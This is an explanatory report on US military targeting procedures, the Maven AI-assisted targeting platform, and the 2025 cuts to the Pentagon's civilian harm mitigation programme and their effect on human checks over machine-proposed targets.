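# Cuts to US civilian harm mitigation and military legal oversight, and their effect on AI-assisted targeting

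## How does the US military choose and check targets, and where does AI come in?

Before American forces attack a target, people have to find and identify it, judge whether an attack is legal, choose a weapon and approve the strike. Software now does part of this work. It searches satellite images for missile launchers, merges reports from many sensors and suggests which aircraft could hit which targets. In 2025, as that software spread, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, with "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025) cut most of the staff who worked to reduce harm to civilians and removed senior military lawyers. The dispute is over whether these steps, which repealed no rule about AI, weakened the human checks on which such rules depend.

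The fullest public account of how those checks work is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual the services use to choose targets together. Some details may have changed since. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon revised the manual in September 2024 and again in April 2026 but has not publicly released either version.

### Three legal tests

The law of war consists of the treaties and customs that bind US forces in armed conflict. Three of its principles bear on whether a commander may attack, for example, an enemy missile depot on the edge of a town.

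Distinction means attackers must tell military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and aim only at military objectives. An object becomes a military objective when it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The depot qualifies. A school is not a military objective by default, but it can become one if troops move in and fire from its windows, and it may stop being one when they leave.

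Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate. The civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. Killing dozens of civilians in an apartment block to destroy one parked army truck would fail this test. Because the test is based on expectations, what the commander knew beforehand matters more than the outcome.

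Precautions in attack are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. If a workshop next to a targeted depot is full by day and empty at night, the commander should strike at night unless the attack has to happen by day. Forces must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

All of this depends on accurate information. A commander who thinks the clinic behind the depot is a warehouse can apply every test in good faith and still get the answer wrong.

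### One target, from detection to assessment

Before anyone has spotted a particular target, such as a depot, the joint force commander sets objectives and priorities, specifies how staff must identify targets, and decides who may approve them.

Then a satellite passes over and photographs launchers in the depot's yard. AI first comes in here, through the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have algorithms tag objects in surveillance footage. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how, in one Army corps, computer vision picks out launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in satellite images, and Maven shows the results to the whole staff in real time. A possible target appears on the screen inside a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart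 System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At this stage the label is only a guess, and human analysts remain responsible for reviewing it.

There is a strong case for automating the first review of satellite images. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's worth of the company's images.

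Next, intelligence staff develop the target. They open an electronic folder on the depot and record what it does, how much the enemy's missile force depends on it, how fast the enemy could repair it and where exactly a weapon should land. Maven mostly helps by bringing the evidence together. At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The platform now also includes large language models, which analysts can question in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief says these models find patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action.

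Agencies outside the command, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the CIA, may then check whether the command has correctly understood what the target is. This step is called vetting, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional. According to their manual, vetting every target would overload the agencies and leave too little attention for the hard cases. The commander asks for vetting when there is a high risk of mistaking a target's function, or when a site may serve both military and civilian purposes. The agencies describe the uncertainty, but their findings do not bind the commander, who remains responsible for the risk.

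In the next step, validation, a board or similar body confirms that the depot fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that define when US forces may use force). It then places the depot on a target list. Intelligence staff separately maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The no-strike list covers only places that someone has added, and it becomes inaccurate if no one updates it.

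Next, planners match a weapon to the target. Maven can rank the available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel. For each option, trained and certified staff estimate collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to nearby people and buildings. The estimate informs the proportionality judgment but doesn't replace it, because the manual forbids deciding a strike by numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold set for the region, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president.

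A judge advocate, a uniformed military lawyer, reviews which targets are chosen and which forces will attack them. Under the manual, a lawyer must be immediately available, and staffs at every level of command should consult one. Judge advocates advise on the law, the rules of engagement and problems such as human shields, but the commander approves the strike, usually by accepting, changing or rejecting a prioritised list of many targets, including the depot.

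Before the strike, the forces involved confirm the target's location and that they have positive identification, meaning the required degree of certainty that it is a lawful target. A Maven user can send the order from the same screen where the yellow box first appeared, then watch the result through drone or satellite feeds. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage to the depot, any harm around it and whether to attack again. Maven can store those assessments.

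Staff have time to review a strike on the depot because it stays where it is, but they have no such time with a launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel. For such cases the manual has a compressed sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, usually carried out within the current 24 hours of operations. Validation, the legal restrictions and the damage estimate still apply, though staff may know less about the target when they strike. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can perform the whole sequence itself, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Shortened review therefore predates Maven, but the software makes it possible in more cases.

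How much AI improves targeting is only partly known. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) studied how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. This result, which comes from exercises, measures efficiency and not how often either cell misidentified a building. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the evidence for the speed is much better than the evidence for the rigour.

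Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that all combatant commands, the regional and functional headquarters that run US operations, already use the Maven platform. A March 2026 memo made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting line in the defense budget.

### Assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and two kinds of legal review

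Maven's role in this chain is AI-assisted targeting, in which software finds, ranks or proposes targets, or matches weapons to them, while a person decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once it is activated. An example would be a drone that loiters over an area, searches for radars and dives on whichever it finds.

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The rules for software that only proposes targets are less specific. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process the military may use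 AI. General guidelines from 2020 also call for appropriate judgment. Any other protection comes from the ordinary targeting process and the people in it.

The line between the two categories is also less firm than the definitions suggest. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defense official said they would be watching whether Maven remains a tool that proposes targets for humans to review or becomes one from which the military does its targeting outright. The official called such a shift "a big deal". Maven counts as assisted because a person approves its proposals. If that person has only a few seconds and no way to question a proposal, the approval still meets the definition but is a much weaker check.

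Military lawyers have two separate jobs in targeting. Judge advocates who serve with a command give strike advice, which concerns a particular attack. Lawyers at the services' headquarters normally conduct weapons reviews, which examine whether forces could lawfully use a new weapon at all, before the military acquires or fields it. A guided bomb can pass its weapons review and still be the wrong weapon to use beside a crowded market. Losing lawyers in one job does not automatically damage the other, so evidence about a headquarters office cannot by itself establish what happens in an operations centre.

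### Formal rules and practical checks

A formal rule is a written requirement, such as the rule that staff must estimate collateral damage. A practical check is the people, time, information and authority that make the requirement effective. In this case, that means a certified analyst on shift who has a recent picture of the neighbourhood and enough time to study it, and whose objection will reach the commander.

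The strongest argument that the 2025 cuts did serious damage accepts that every rule is still in place, but holds that a rule requiring human judgment protects civilians only as far as the human can judge. Commanders do not inspect the satellite images or find out who lives near a target themselves. They depend on analysts, lawyers and, until the cuts, the specialists of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation and response programme (CHMR). On this argument, a commander without these people still makes the decision and has the same legal responsibility, but knows less and hears fewer objections.

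AI makes the argument more pressing because it produces more proposals for the remaining staff to check. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 people shared that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. No one has shown that a real cell works at that rate, but it indicates how little time people could have for each decision. Gary Corn, a former lawyer to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an investigation into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. Someone has to know enough to answer that question before the strike. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval alone may not secure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported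 in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

In a 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against relying on automation for targeting expertise. They gave the example of weather data that reaches a user directly from another machine. The user may not know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster has looked at it, and may accept a risk based on expired information.

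Defenders of the current arrangements point out that the cuts did not change the law of war. Commanders still answer for their strikes, judge advocates still advise them, and validation, the no-strike list and damage estimates are established parts of the procedure. On this view, the advisers were never the safeguard, because the system deliberately makes one person decide and answer for the decision. Even the intelligence agencies' vetting was optional and could not stop a strike. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026. The older, slower process was not especially careful either. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as manual work with many chances for error, and a commander who sees all the evidence on one map may well judge better than one who waits for printouts from several terminals.

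In a March 2026 statement, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and said that AI can turn work that once took hours, sometimes days, into seconds. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes the statement at the start of a study of such software. Cooper's promise describes the formal rule. Whether the added speed helps civilians depends on what people used to do in those hours and whether anyone still does it.

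## What did the civilian harm programme add to those checks?

Before 2022, targeting staff already had to identify a target, estimate the collateral damage and consult a lawyer. Through CHMR, the Pentagon set out to give those staff better information about civilians, colleagues who would challenge an identification, and a record of past mistakes.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered work on the programme on January 27, 2022. The order followed troubling press reports and demands for an overhaul, according to InterAction's *Civil Society Guidance for the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), a set of proposals from non-governmental organisations. CIVIC (2022), a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, complained of more than 20 years of repeated harm without meaningful accountability or learning. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response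 Action Plan* (2022) followed that August. It set out 11 objectives and 133 actions for Pentagon offices to complete by September 30, 2025, the end of the fiscal year.

Much of the plan repeated earlier recommendations. *Civilian Harm* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the plan captured 61 of 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies, mostly by the military itself. According to the plan, targeting staff had concentrated on effects on the enemy and had fewer resources for understanding effects on civilians. The plan also described misidentification as a frequent cause of civilian harm.

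In December 2023 Austin approved the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), known as Instruction 3000.17, which made the programme standing policy. Both documents go beyond the law of war but state that they create no new legal duties. For instance, a commander does not break the law merely by setting aside a red team's objection.

### Knowing what stands around a target

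In the example of the missile depot on the edge of a town, the plan's term "civilian environment" covers the people nearby and the clinics, power lines, water plants and organisations they rely on. Combatant commands were to set up Civilian Environment Teams to study it, starting with two people at each of nine commands. A typical team would eventually have an intelligence analyst, a civil engineer, an urban planner and a specialist in the local population. The teams would use information from aid groups, foreign governments and public sources as well as secret intelligence.

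Such a team could catch outdated data. Suppose software labels a building as a warehouse, but the town's clinic moved into it last spring. A new satellite image may not reveal the change, because the roof looks the same. An aid organisation that supplies the clinic would know, and Instruction 3000.17 directs commands to have a process for adding such information to their no-strike lists.

The engineer could also catch labels that were correct but incomplete. A substation may power both an enemy radar and the pumps that bring water to a hospital. Software can correctly recognise the substation but miss the effect on the hospital if no one has recorded the connection.

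The plan therefore also called for adding civilian data to the intelligence databases and command systems that targeting staff already used. This matters for a platform such as Maven, which can only display what its sources contain. For example, a clinic that nobody has recorded in those sources as a clinic could appear on the map as a warehouse.

### Challenging an identification

A red team is a group that works independently of the planning staff and argues against their conclusions. The action plan assigned red teams to help prevent mistaken identifications and required the Army to open a school for them.

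A red team looking at the depot would ask what else could explain the evidence. Long tubes on a lorry might be rockets or pipes for a well. If software labels them as rockets, an analyst may repeat the label in a report, and a second analyst may cite that report. The staff then appear to have three sources when they have one image. A red team can trace the reports back to that image and ask someone to look at it again. The same method works for a misclassified building.

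Red teaming takes time, and the teams were small. The plan asked for two red team staff at each of eight combatant commands at first and four later, plus four at each subordinate command responsible for strikes. Two people could examine the hardest cases on a target list, but they could not re-examine hundreds of machine proposals a day, so their value would depend on someone choosing the right cases for them.

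The plan also required staff to be trained to counter cognitive bias, both before they deployed and during exercises. Its main example was confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. An analyst who expects launchers in the yard may mistake a water tanker for one.

Software brings a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. A precise-looking score can make this worse. The plan does not mention automation bias, so whether staff learned to question a score depended on who wrote each course. The Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the military's most sensitive missions, developed its own bias training and required it before deployment. Even good training has limits, because the same person still has to notice reasons for doubt under the same time pressure.

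### Learning from mistaken strikes

The plan gave commands a second kind of review after a strike, in addition to the usual damage assessment. Civilian harm assessment cells run this review and look for people the strike hurt.

Under Instruction 3000.17, the cell gathers reports from military units, aid groups, journalists, social media and the public. It then compares the date and place of the reported harm with records of US operations. If an operation could have caused the harm, people who had no part in that operation assess whether it "more likely than not" did. They estimate the number of dead and injured where possible, identify causes and recommend changes. If new information could alter the result, the case reopens.

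This review can reveal that a strike recorded as a success was a mistake. Drone footage shows a bomb striking the supposed warehouse, and the staff record a hit. Local reports then describe dead patients. A cell could discover that the target folder relied on information from before the clinic moved in, and warn staff who are still using that information. The finding comes too late for those patients, but image-recognition software that misreads one roof is likely to misread similar roofs, so a prompt finding could prevent another mistake.

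The Pentagon had never kept a comprehensive database of civilian harm, and the plan told the Army to build one covering every command. If three commands had each struck farm sheds that software mistook for barracks, an analyst with all three records could recognise a fault in the software. One command's cell might see only its own case and would probably treat it as an isolated accident.

The instruction lists the minimum information that commands must keep, including the date, place, weapon, target description, type of targeting and lessons learned. The list does not include whether software proposed the target, though the Army could have added this. Without that entry, an analyst could not easily compare the error rates of targets proposed by software and by people. Under a separate action in the plan, command systems were to save a digital record of each operation for later investigations.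 If those records had included the software's labels and scores at the time of a strike, investigators could have seen what the operator saw.

### Specialists in the commands and at the Center

The action plan estimated that the programme would need 166 full-time positions across the Pentagon in its first year. Central Command would get 16, the most of any combatant command. Seven of these were for civilian harm officers at its headquarters and subordinate forces, whose job was to address civilian harm in plans, exercises and choices of equipment.

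These officers could catch failures to share information. A civil affairs team might know that displaced families are sleeping in the depot's vehicle sheds, while the targeting staff know only what appears in Maven. The officer's working group would put the two teams in contact. The officer could also ask awkward questions when a command adopts new software, such as whether its developers had tested it on images of the region where it would be used.

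The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (the Center) supported all of them. Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate it. The Army set it up, with a planned staff of about 30 at first and 50 to 70 later. Commands could ask the Center for remote help or for experts on site, which gave small headquarters access to expertise they could not maintain themselves. The Center would also train the assessment cells, study trends across the military and check whether commands were still applying past lessons.

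### What the documents say about AI

The civilian harm action plan names AI as a technology to use only once. One of its 133 actions is for the Pentagon's research chief to report on systems that could reduce civilian harm, including "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence/machine learning and augmented reality". Another action mentions an intelligence database with "machine-assisted" in its name. The plan treats AI as a possible aid and does not discuss the errors AI could introduce.

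The chapters of Instruction 3000.17 that assign duties and govern targeting do not mention AI, only "emerging technologies". They call for tools that combine information from many sensors and show commanders where civilians are, similar to what Maven does for targets. But neither the plan nor those chapters explain how staff should check a machine's proposal or how much weight to give its score.

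The rules apply however a target was found, which makes the omission less serious. If Maven flags the depot, the command's identification criteria, no-strike list and damage estimate apply as they would if an analyst had spotted it. The programme was useful for AI-assisted targeting because its general skills happened to suit the new problem, but nobody had designed it for software that could produce proposals faster than a small team could question them.

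### How far the programme had got by February 2025

The best evidence comes from the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, whose evaluators examined all 133 actions. In February 2025 none of the 11 objectives was complete. The main text of the report counts seven as mostly complete and four as partly complete, but Appendix B counts six as mostly complete and five as partly complete, including the one on misidentification and cognitive bias. The report does not explain the difference.

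The grades are also generous. An action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the responsible offices had finished it or still seemed likely to finish it by the final deadline. An objective counted as mostly complete if more than half of its actions met that standard. A command could therefore have little working capacity to carry out an objective graded "mostly complete".

Most commands had set up assessment cells or chosen coordinators, but only a few had practised using the cells, and their staff still lacked training. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had published an instruction for the cells, but it lacked the minimum standards the plan required, such as a common list of questions. The Defense Intelligence Agency had become the designated producer of civilian environment analysis, but the commands' own intelligence products did not yet include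 it.

The database was less ready than the report's summary suggests. According to Appendix B, user testing showed that the platform "remained unusable", with serious problems in its data management and interfaces, although the summary describes it as on track for first use on October 1, 2025. The Army had completed three of five planned test releases, but it later stopped funding the project, which still needed substantial work.

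The programme's guidance arrived late. Officials were supposed to submit Instruction 3000.17 to the defense secretary by the end of September 2022, but it took effect only in December 2023. The programme's steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began, and for some actions it still listed only "combatant commands". By February 2025, half of the ten commands had drafted their own civilian harm policies. Officials from 14 parts of the Pentagon also reported trouble finding and training qualified staff.

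The Joint Staff disputed several of these findings, arguing that the steering committee had tracked progress properly and completed its own objective by December 2024. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence. The evaluators had asked to attend a committee meeting and to see the tracking tool, but policy officials had refused both.

The programme had also made progress. The Center was teaching a basic course and helping commands, the Army had reopened its red team school in August 2023, and the Joint Staff had revised eight joint manuals, including the one on targeting. All of the offices were still working at that point. After February 2025, officials' proposals to shrink or end the programme halted much of its work. The evaluators judged every objective at risk, and none was fully in place by the deadline.

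Nobody knows how many civilians the programme protected. GAO recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set performance goals and measure the plan's effect, because some officials did not know what would count as improvement. The Pentagon disagreed with the recommendation, according to the inspector general. No measured fall in civilian deaths supports the programme, so the case for it depends on how well its parts address known causes of mistaken strikes. There is also no baseline for measuring the effect of losing it.

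### The missing standard for certainty

US forces must positively identify a target before a strike, but the military has no common standard for how certain they must be, a weakness directly relevant to AI-assisted targeting.

Image-recognition software typically attaches a score to each label, perhaps 0.9 for "missile launcher". At best, if developers have tested the software on similar images, about nine in ten objects with that score are launchers. The share may be lower in unfamiliar terrain. The score is not the probability that the object is a lawful target, and it does not show whether the launcher is a decoy or whether a family is sheltering beside it.

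When targets are rare, even accurate software can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. If it finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, it produces 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones. An officer who knows only the 1 percent figure could easily trust an alert far too much.

Someone must therefore decide how a score counts towards positive identification. Under the action plan, each combatant command had to publish an identification policy covering the appropriate level of certainty about a target's location and function. The Joint Staff had to standardise the terms for levels of certainty across operations and intelligence manuals.

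The Joint Staff did adopt a common set of terms across the manuals. The inspector general considered this inadequate because the manuals are official advice and do not bind commanders. The Joint Staff had also not standardised the confidence levels that officers need to establish positive identification. It replied that the plan had asked only for common terms in the manuals. The wording favours the Joint Staff's position, since Instruction 3000.17 gives it the same task in almost the same words. But according to the instruction, the task was meant to improve targeting decisions and reduce misidentification, and common terms achieve little if each command attaches a different requirement to them.

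One headquarters might accept a score of 0.8 from a single image as "high confidence", while another requires 0.95 and a second source. If the first sends a target to the second through shared software, the officer who approves the strike may assume that the target has met the stricter standard. More software makes this confusion more likely, because headquarters receive labels and scores without the analyst who could explain them.

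A reason to let requirements vary is that troops under fire cannot wait for the certainty possible in a planned strike on a depot. The plan deliberately left commanders room to adapt. With a common scale, each command could still set its own threshold, and others would know what it meant.

In a separate advisory on February 12, 2026 (DODIG-2026-056), the inspector general urged the Pentagon to standardise targeting terminology and adopt other good practices. The advisory came after the cuts, but the lack of standard terminology predates them. The Joint Staff's task was due in fiscal year 2023, and the evaluators had already questioned its work in their February 2025 assessment. Restoring every lost CHMR position would not by itself give the commands a common way to interpret a machine's score.

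## What was cut from the programme, and what is left?

The Pentagon shrank the civilian harm programme without announcing a decision. In early 2025, officials proposed closing all or most of it, and it lost staff and money while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had yet to answer those proposals. Instruction 3000.17 and the law that requires the Center stayed in force throughout.

### How the cuts happened

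Before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and before Hegseth took office, members of Trump's transition team asked military officials to review the Center and consider closing it, according to Ryan's Atlantic article *Pete Hegseth’s Hostility to Battlefield Restraint*.

The Department of Defense Inspector General found that in February the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately gave Hegseth options for eliminating or greatly reducing the Center. The Army also recommended scrapping the action plan and Instruction 3000.17.

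*Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*, a New York Times story by Ismay and Khan, reported that staff at the Pentagon's civilian harm policy office learned in early March that their office and the Center would close. Some commands had already begun making cuts by then. An official at one command told the inspector general's evaluators that it had given up most of its CHMR staff and duties as of March. In April, five current and former officials told the news site The Intercept (2025) that the Pentagon was eliminating or shrinking offices, programmes and posts.

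The Center stayed open because a law required it and only Congress could repeal that law. The Pentagon asked Congress to do so on May 29, 2025, but the law was still in force when the inspector general reported a year later. In its June 2025 budget estimates, the Pentagon cut the programme's funding for the next fiscal year and eliminated posts at the combatant commands, the military departments, the policy office and the Joint Staff. The Army stopped paying for the civilian harm database and for red team instructors. As of September 2025, the programme's steering committee had not met since December 2024.

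By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals. The delay itself did damage, because an official at one command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. But some work continued. For instance, Indo-Pacific Command issued its own civilian harm instruction in May 2025, after the notices to staff.

### The commanders' poll

Shortly after taking office, Hegseth polled the military's top commanders about cutting the programme. The poll became public only in August 2026, through ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), an investigation by a nonprofit newsroom. It offered three options:

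- cut 65 percent of the staff but keep the programme operating
- keep only a small central office in Washington
- eliminate the programme

Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut. The leaders of the two commands responsible for nuclear weapons and for cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme.

Central Command pressed to keep its full staff of 16. Its leaders argued in a memo that cuts would make lethal operations less efficient, because staff would know less about the battlefield and be more likely to misidentify targets. They also told Hegseth's top staff that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". General Erik Kurilla, who then led Central Command, and several other senior officers appealed to Hegseth to keep the programme. The Joint Staff sided with the commanders against the Army. ProPublica reporter Megan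 Rose said in NPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) that commanders also cited a moral interest in protecting civilians.

None of the commanders wanted to close the programme, but nine accepted losing about two-thirds of its staff, the mildest option in the poll. Rose therefore overstated the result when telling NPR that all the commanders had rejected the idea of cuts. The commanders' choices show that they valued the programme more than Hegseth did, but not how much of it they thought they needed.

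The account of the poll relies on a memo that ProPublica reviewed and on officials who spoke anonymously. The Pentagon did not respond to questions about it. But the commanders' reasons match what Joint Staff and command officials separately told the inspector general, which was that the cuts would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, and that misidentified targets waste munitions. Commands rarely want to lose posts, so some of this may be self-interest. Still, the commanders whom the programme supposedly held back told Hegseth that it helped them hit the right targets.

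### The case for the cuts

Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the focus on civilian security "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later promised hundreds of generals and admirals "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". According to NPR, he has long complained that lawyers, bureaucrats and others restrict what troops can do.

The Army argued in a February 2025 memo that the programme was redundant. ProPublica attributes the memo to an acting secretary of the Army, while the inspector general attributes the Army's proposal to the secretary. Other critics, whose argument ProPublica summarised in March 2026, said that the law of war and the targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could discourage commanders from adapting operations quickly.

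The programme's record partly supports this case. After two and a half years, none of its 11 objectives was complete, and nobody had measured whether it protected anyone. Officials estimated that all civilian protection work across the commands cost about $80 million before the cuts, according to ProPublica. That is a very small part of the defense budget, but it was reasonable to ask what the spending achieved.

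The claim of redundancy is less convincing for particular jobs. Targeting staff had to maintain no-strike lists long before 2022, but that duty does not give anyone time to find out that a clinic has moved. Joseph Votel, a retired general and former head of Central Command, told NPR that the effort was meant to inform commanders, not to constrain them further (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). But an adviser with no veto can still slow a strike by asking questions, and critics and supporters partly disagree about whether the answers are worth the delay.

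The Pentagon's formal replies to the inspector general were milder than Hegseth's speeches. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote in December 2025 that the Center still had full-time staff despite "recent restructuring". He said that the Center and the department's policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and promised to review the Center by the end of January 2026 and the policy by the end of that year. The Joint Staff said the Pentagon was still meeting its legal duties, but the inspector general disputes this. The Joint Staff also said that red team training had ended because the Army's courses had not met the threshold for funding.

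### How many people are left

The best-documented figures are for the Center. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes the Center's unreleased annual report for fiscal year 2025, dated April 4, 2026. The Center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of the year, seven civilians and two troops. Two defense officials confirmed that it still had nine in July 2026.

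Most other figures come from current and former officials, and they don't fully agree.

| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | 40 | 9 | The Intercept, July 2026, from the annual report |
| The Center | roughly 30 | no figure | ProPublica, March 2026 |
| Central Command | 10 | 1, then "a handful" of posts refilled for the Iran war | ProPublica, March 2026 |
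| Central Command | 16 | 1 | ProPublica, August 2026 |
| Whole programme | about 200 | about 10 percent | ProPublica, March 2026 |
| Whole programme | a little under 200 | about two dozen | ProPublica, August 2026 |
| Whole programme | more than 150 | about two dozen | NPR, August 2026 |

The staffing figures probably differ partly because they include different groups of people. The Center's figure of 40 included contractors and troops as well as civilian employees, so a count without contractors would be lower.

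Vacancies may explain why Central Command has two starting figures, 16 and ten. The action plan assigned it 16 posts, but many parts of the Pentagon struggled to hire qualified people. Six of the posts may have been empty, or held by people who mainly did other work, which would leave a team of ten. None of the sources confirms this. The command's leaders said they needed at least nine people to function, but only one remained.

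The programme's size also looks larger if part-time staff are counted. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that it had only two dedicated CHMR posts and that others did such work alongside their main jobs. According to ProPublica, some of the two dozen staff who remained when the Iran war began were also part-time, so the headcount may understate the loss of working hours.

The percentage cut is similar whichever starting total is right. Going from 200 people to 24 is a cut of 88 percent, and going from 150 to 24 is a cut of 84 percent.

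Less is publicly known about the money. The Center's annual budget was $7 million before the cuts. Its annual report confirms that the Pentagon cut CHMR budgets across the department for fiscal year 2026, but The Intercept does not give an amount. In July 2026, Crow and Warren (2026) and eight other Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth with questions about the programme, including its current staffing and funding, and asked for a reply by July 9. The Pentagon declined to answer ProPublica's questions about the letter and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

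### What the lost staff and tools did

The programme had staff at every combatant command to advise commanders on civilian harm, according to Hunke, who works on US policy at CIVIC. They watched who went in and out of a building to tell a headquarters from a school, as NPR described, and considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough. One adviser cannot cover a command headquarters that works day and night, but former personnel told ProPublica that by March 2026 most commands had at most one.

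Much of the programme's work happened long before a strike. Former personnel said that, had the programme been intact, teams would have begun mapping civilian life in Iran months before the 2026 war and checked and updated the no-strike list. Targeting staff can still do this, but they have to fit it around finding targets. This does not mean that a full team would have prevented the strike on a school in Minab on the war's first day.

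Joint Special Operations Command had only three CHMR advisers, but its head at the time, Admiral Frank Bradley, ordered thorough reviews of mistaken strikes that had harmed civilians and used the findings to require changes. This account comes from the notes of Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Center until the Pentagon put him on leave in March 2025, and who now publicly criticises its leadership. If he is right, the programme's influence depended on the commander as well as on the number of advisers.

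The end of red team training will probably have a slower effect. People who took the Army's course still have the skills, but as they move to other jobs, the commands will have fewer trained staff. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that it and the Center have begun talks with a red teaming centre at the University at Albany about alternative training.

The loss of the database is harder to judge. It was due to enter use on October 1, 2025, but users had already found it unusable in testing, so the commands never had a working version. The Army might have fixed it, although more testing could also have revealed further problems.

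The designers meant the cancelled database to support three of the Center's nine legal purposes, and the Joint Staff expected it to standardise how commands report civilian harm. Without a shared system, it is harder to compare records across commands and spot repeated errors.

Some commands also cannot easily receive reports from outside the military. After US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, tried to send its evidence to Southern Command. The Intercept reported that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the material to the Center, which by then had nine staff.

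The cuts may not have caused Southern Command's problem. In February 2025 it had only a draft civilian harm policy, and most commands had little recent experience of strikes. But the cuts took away much of the help that such a command could have used to build a working system. Before the cuts, the Center had given basic training to 212 people from the commands, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and elsewhere.

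*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the retreat from the programme left people harmed by US strikes without access to repair and amends. The problem partly predates the retreat. According to a Stimson Center report cited by ProPublica, the military was already slow to offer compensation while the programme was growing.

The US has also withdrawn from some of its work with allies. In September 2026 a multinational group met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat. The US had co-founded the effort but sent no delegation, as Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

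### The Center today and the proposed restoration

The nine people at the Center still produce some work. They contributed to a classified study of the spring 2025 air campaign in Yemen and developed a prototype AI assistant for analysing civilian environment data. Their influence on operations is doubtful. Bryant told The Intercept that the Center's part in the Yemen study was "nominal", and a current defense official said it was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the campaign. Bryant believes that Hegseth's team kept the Center mostly so the team could claim to follow the law. Colby did cite the Center's full-time staff as evidence of compliance, but that doesn't show why the Pentagon kept them.

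In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring part of the programme. His memo to Hegseth called for 70 full-time staff, or 35 percent of the original programme, ProPublica reported. That is the share that would have remained under the 65 percent cut that nine commanders accepted in the 2025 poll. Several defense officials said the commanders also endorsed the new plan.

Under the proposal, every regional command could rebuild its civilian harm staff. The Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, which officials say would give it more influence and make it easier to work with the Navy and Air Force. Colby wrote that the smaller programme would handle investigations of civilian harm, reports to Congress and payments to victims. All of this work takes place after a strike. How much the restored staff would help before a strike would depend on what each command asked them to do. ProPublica's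 account of the memo doesn't mention the database or red team training.

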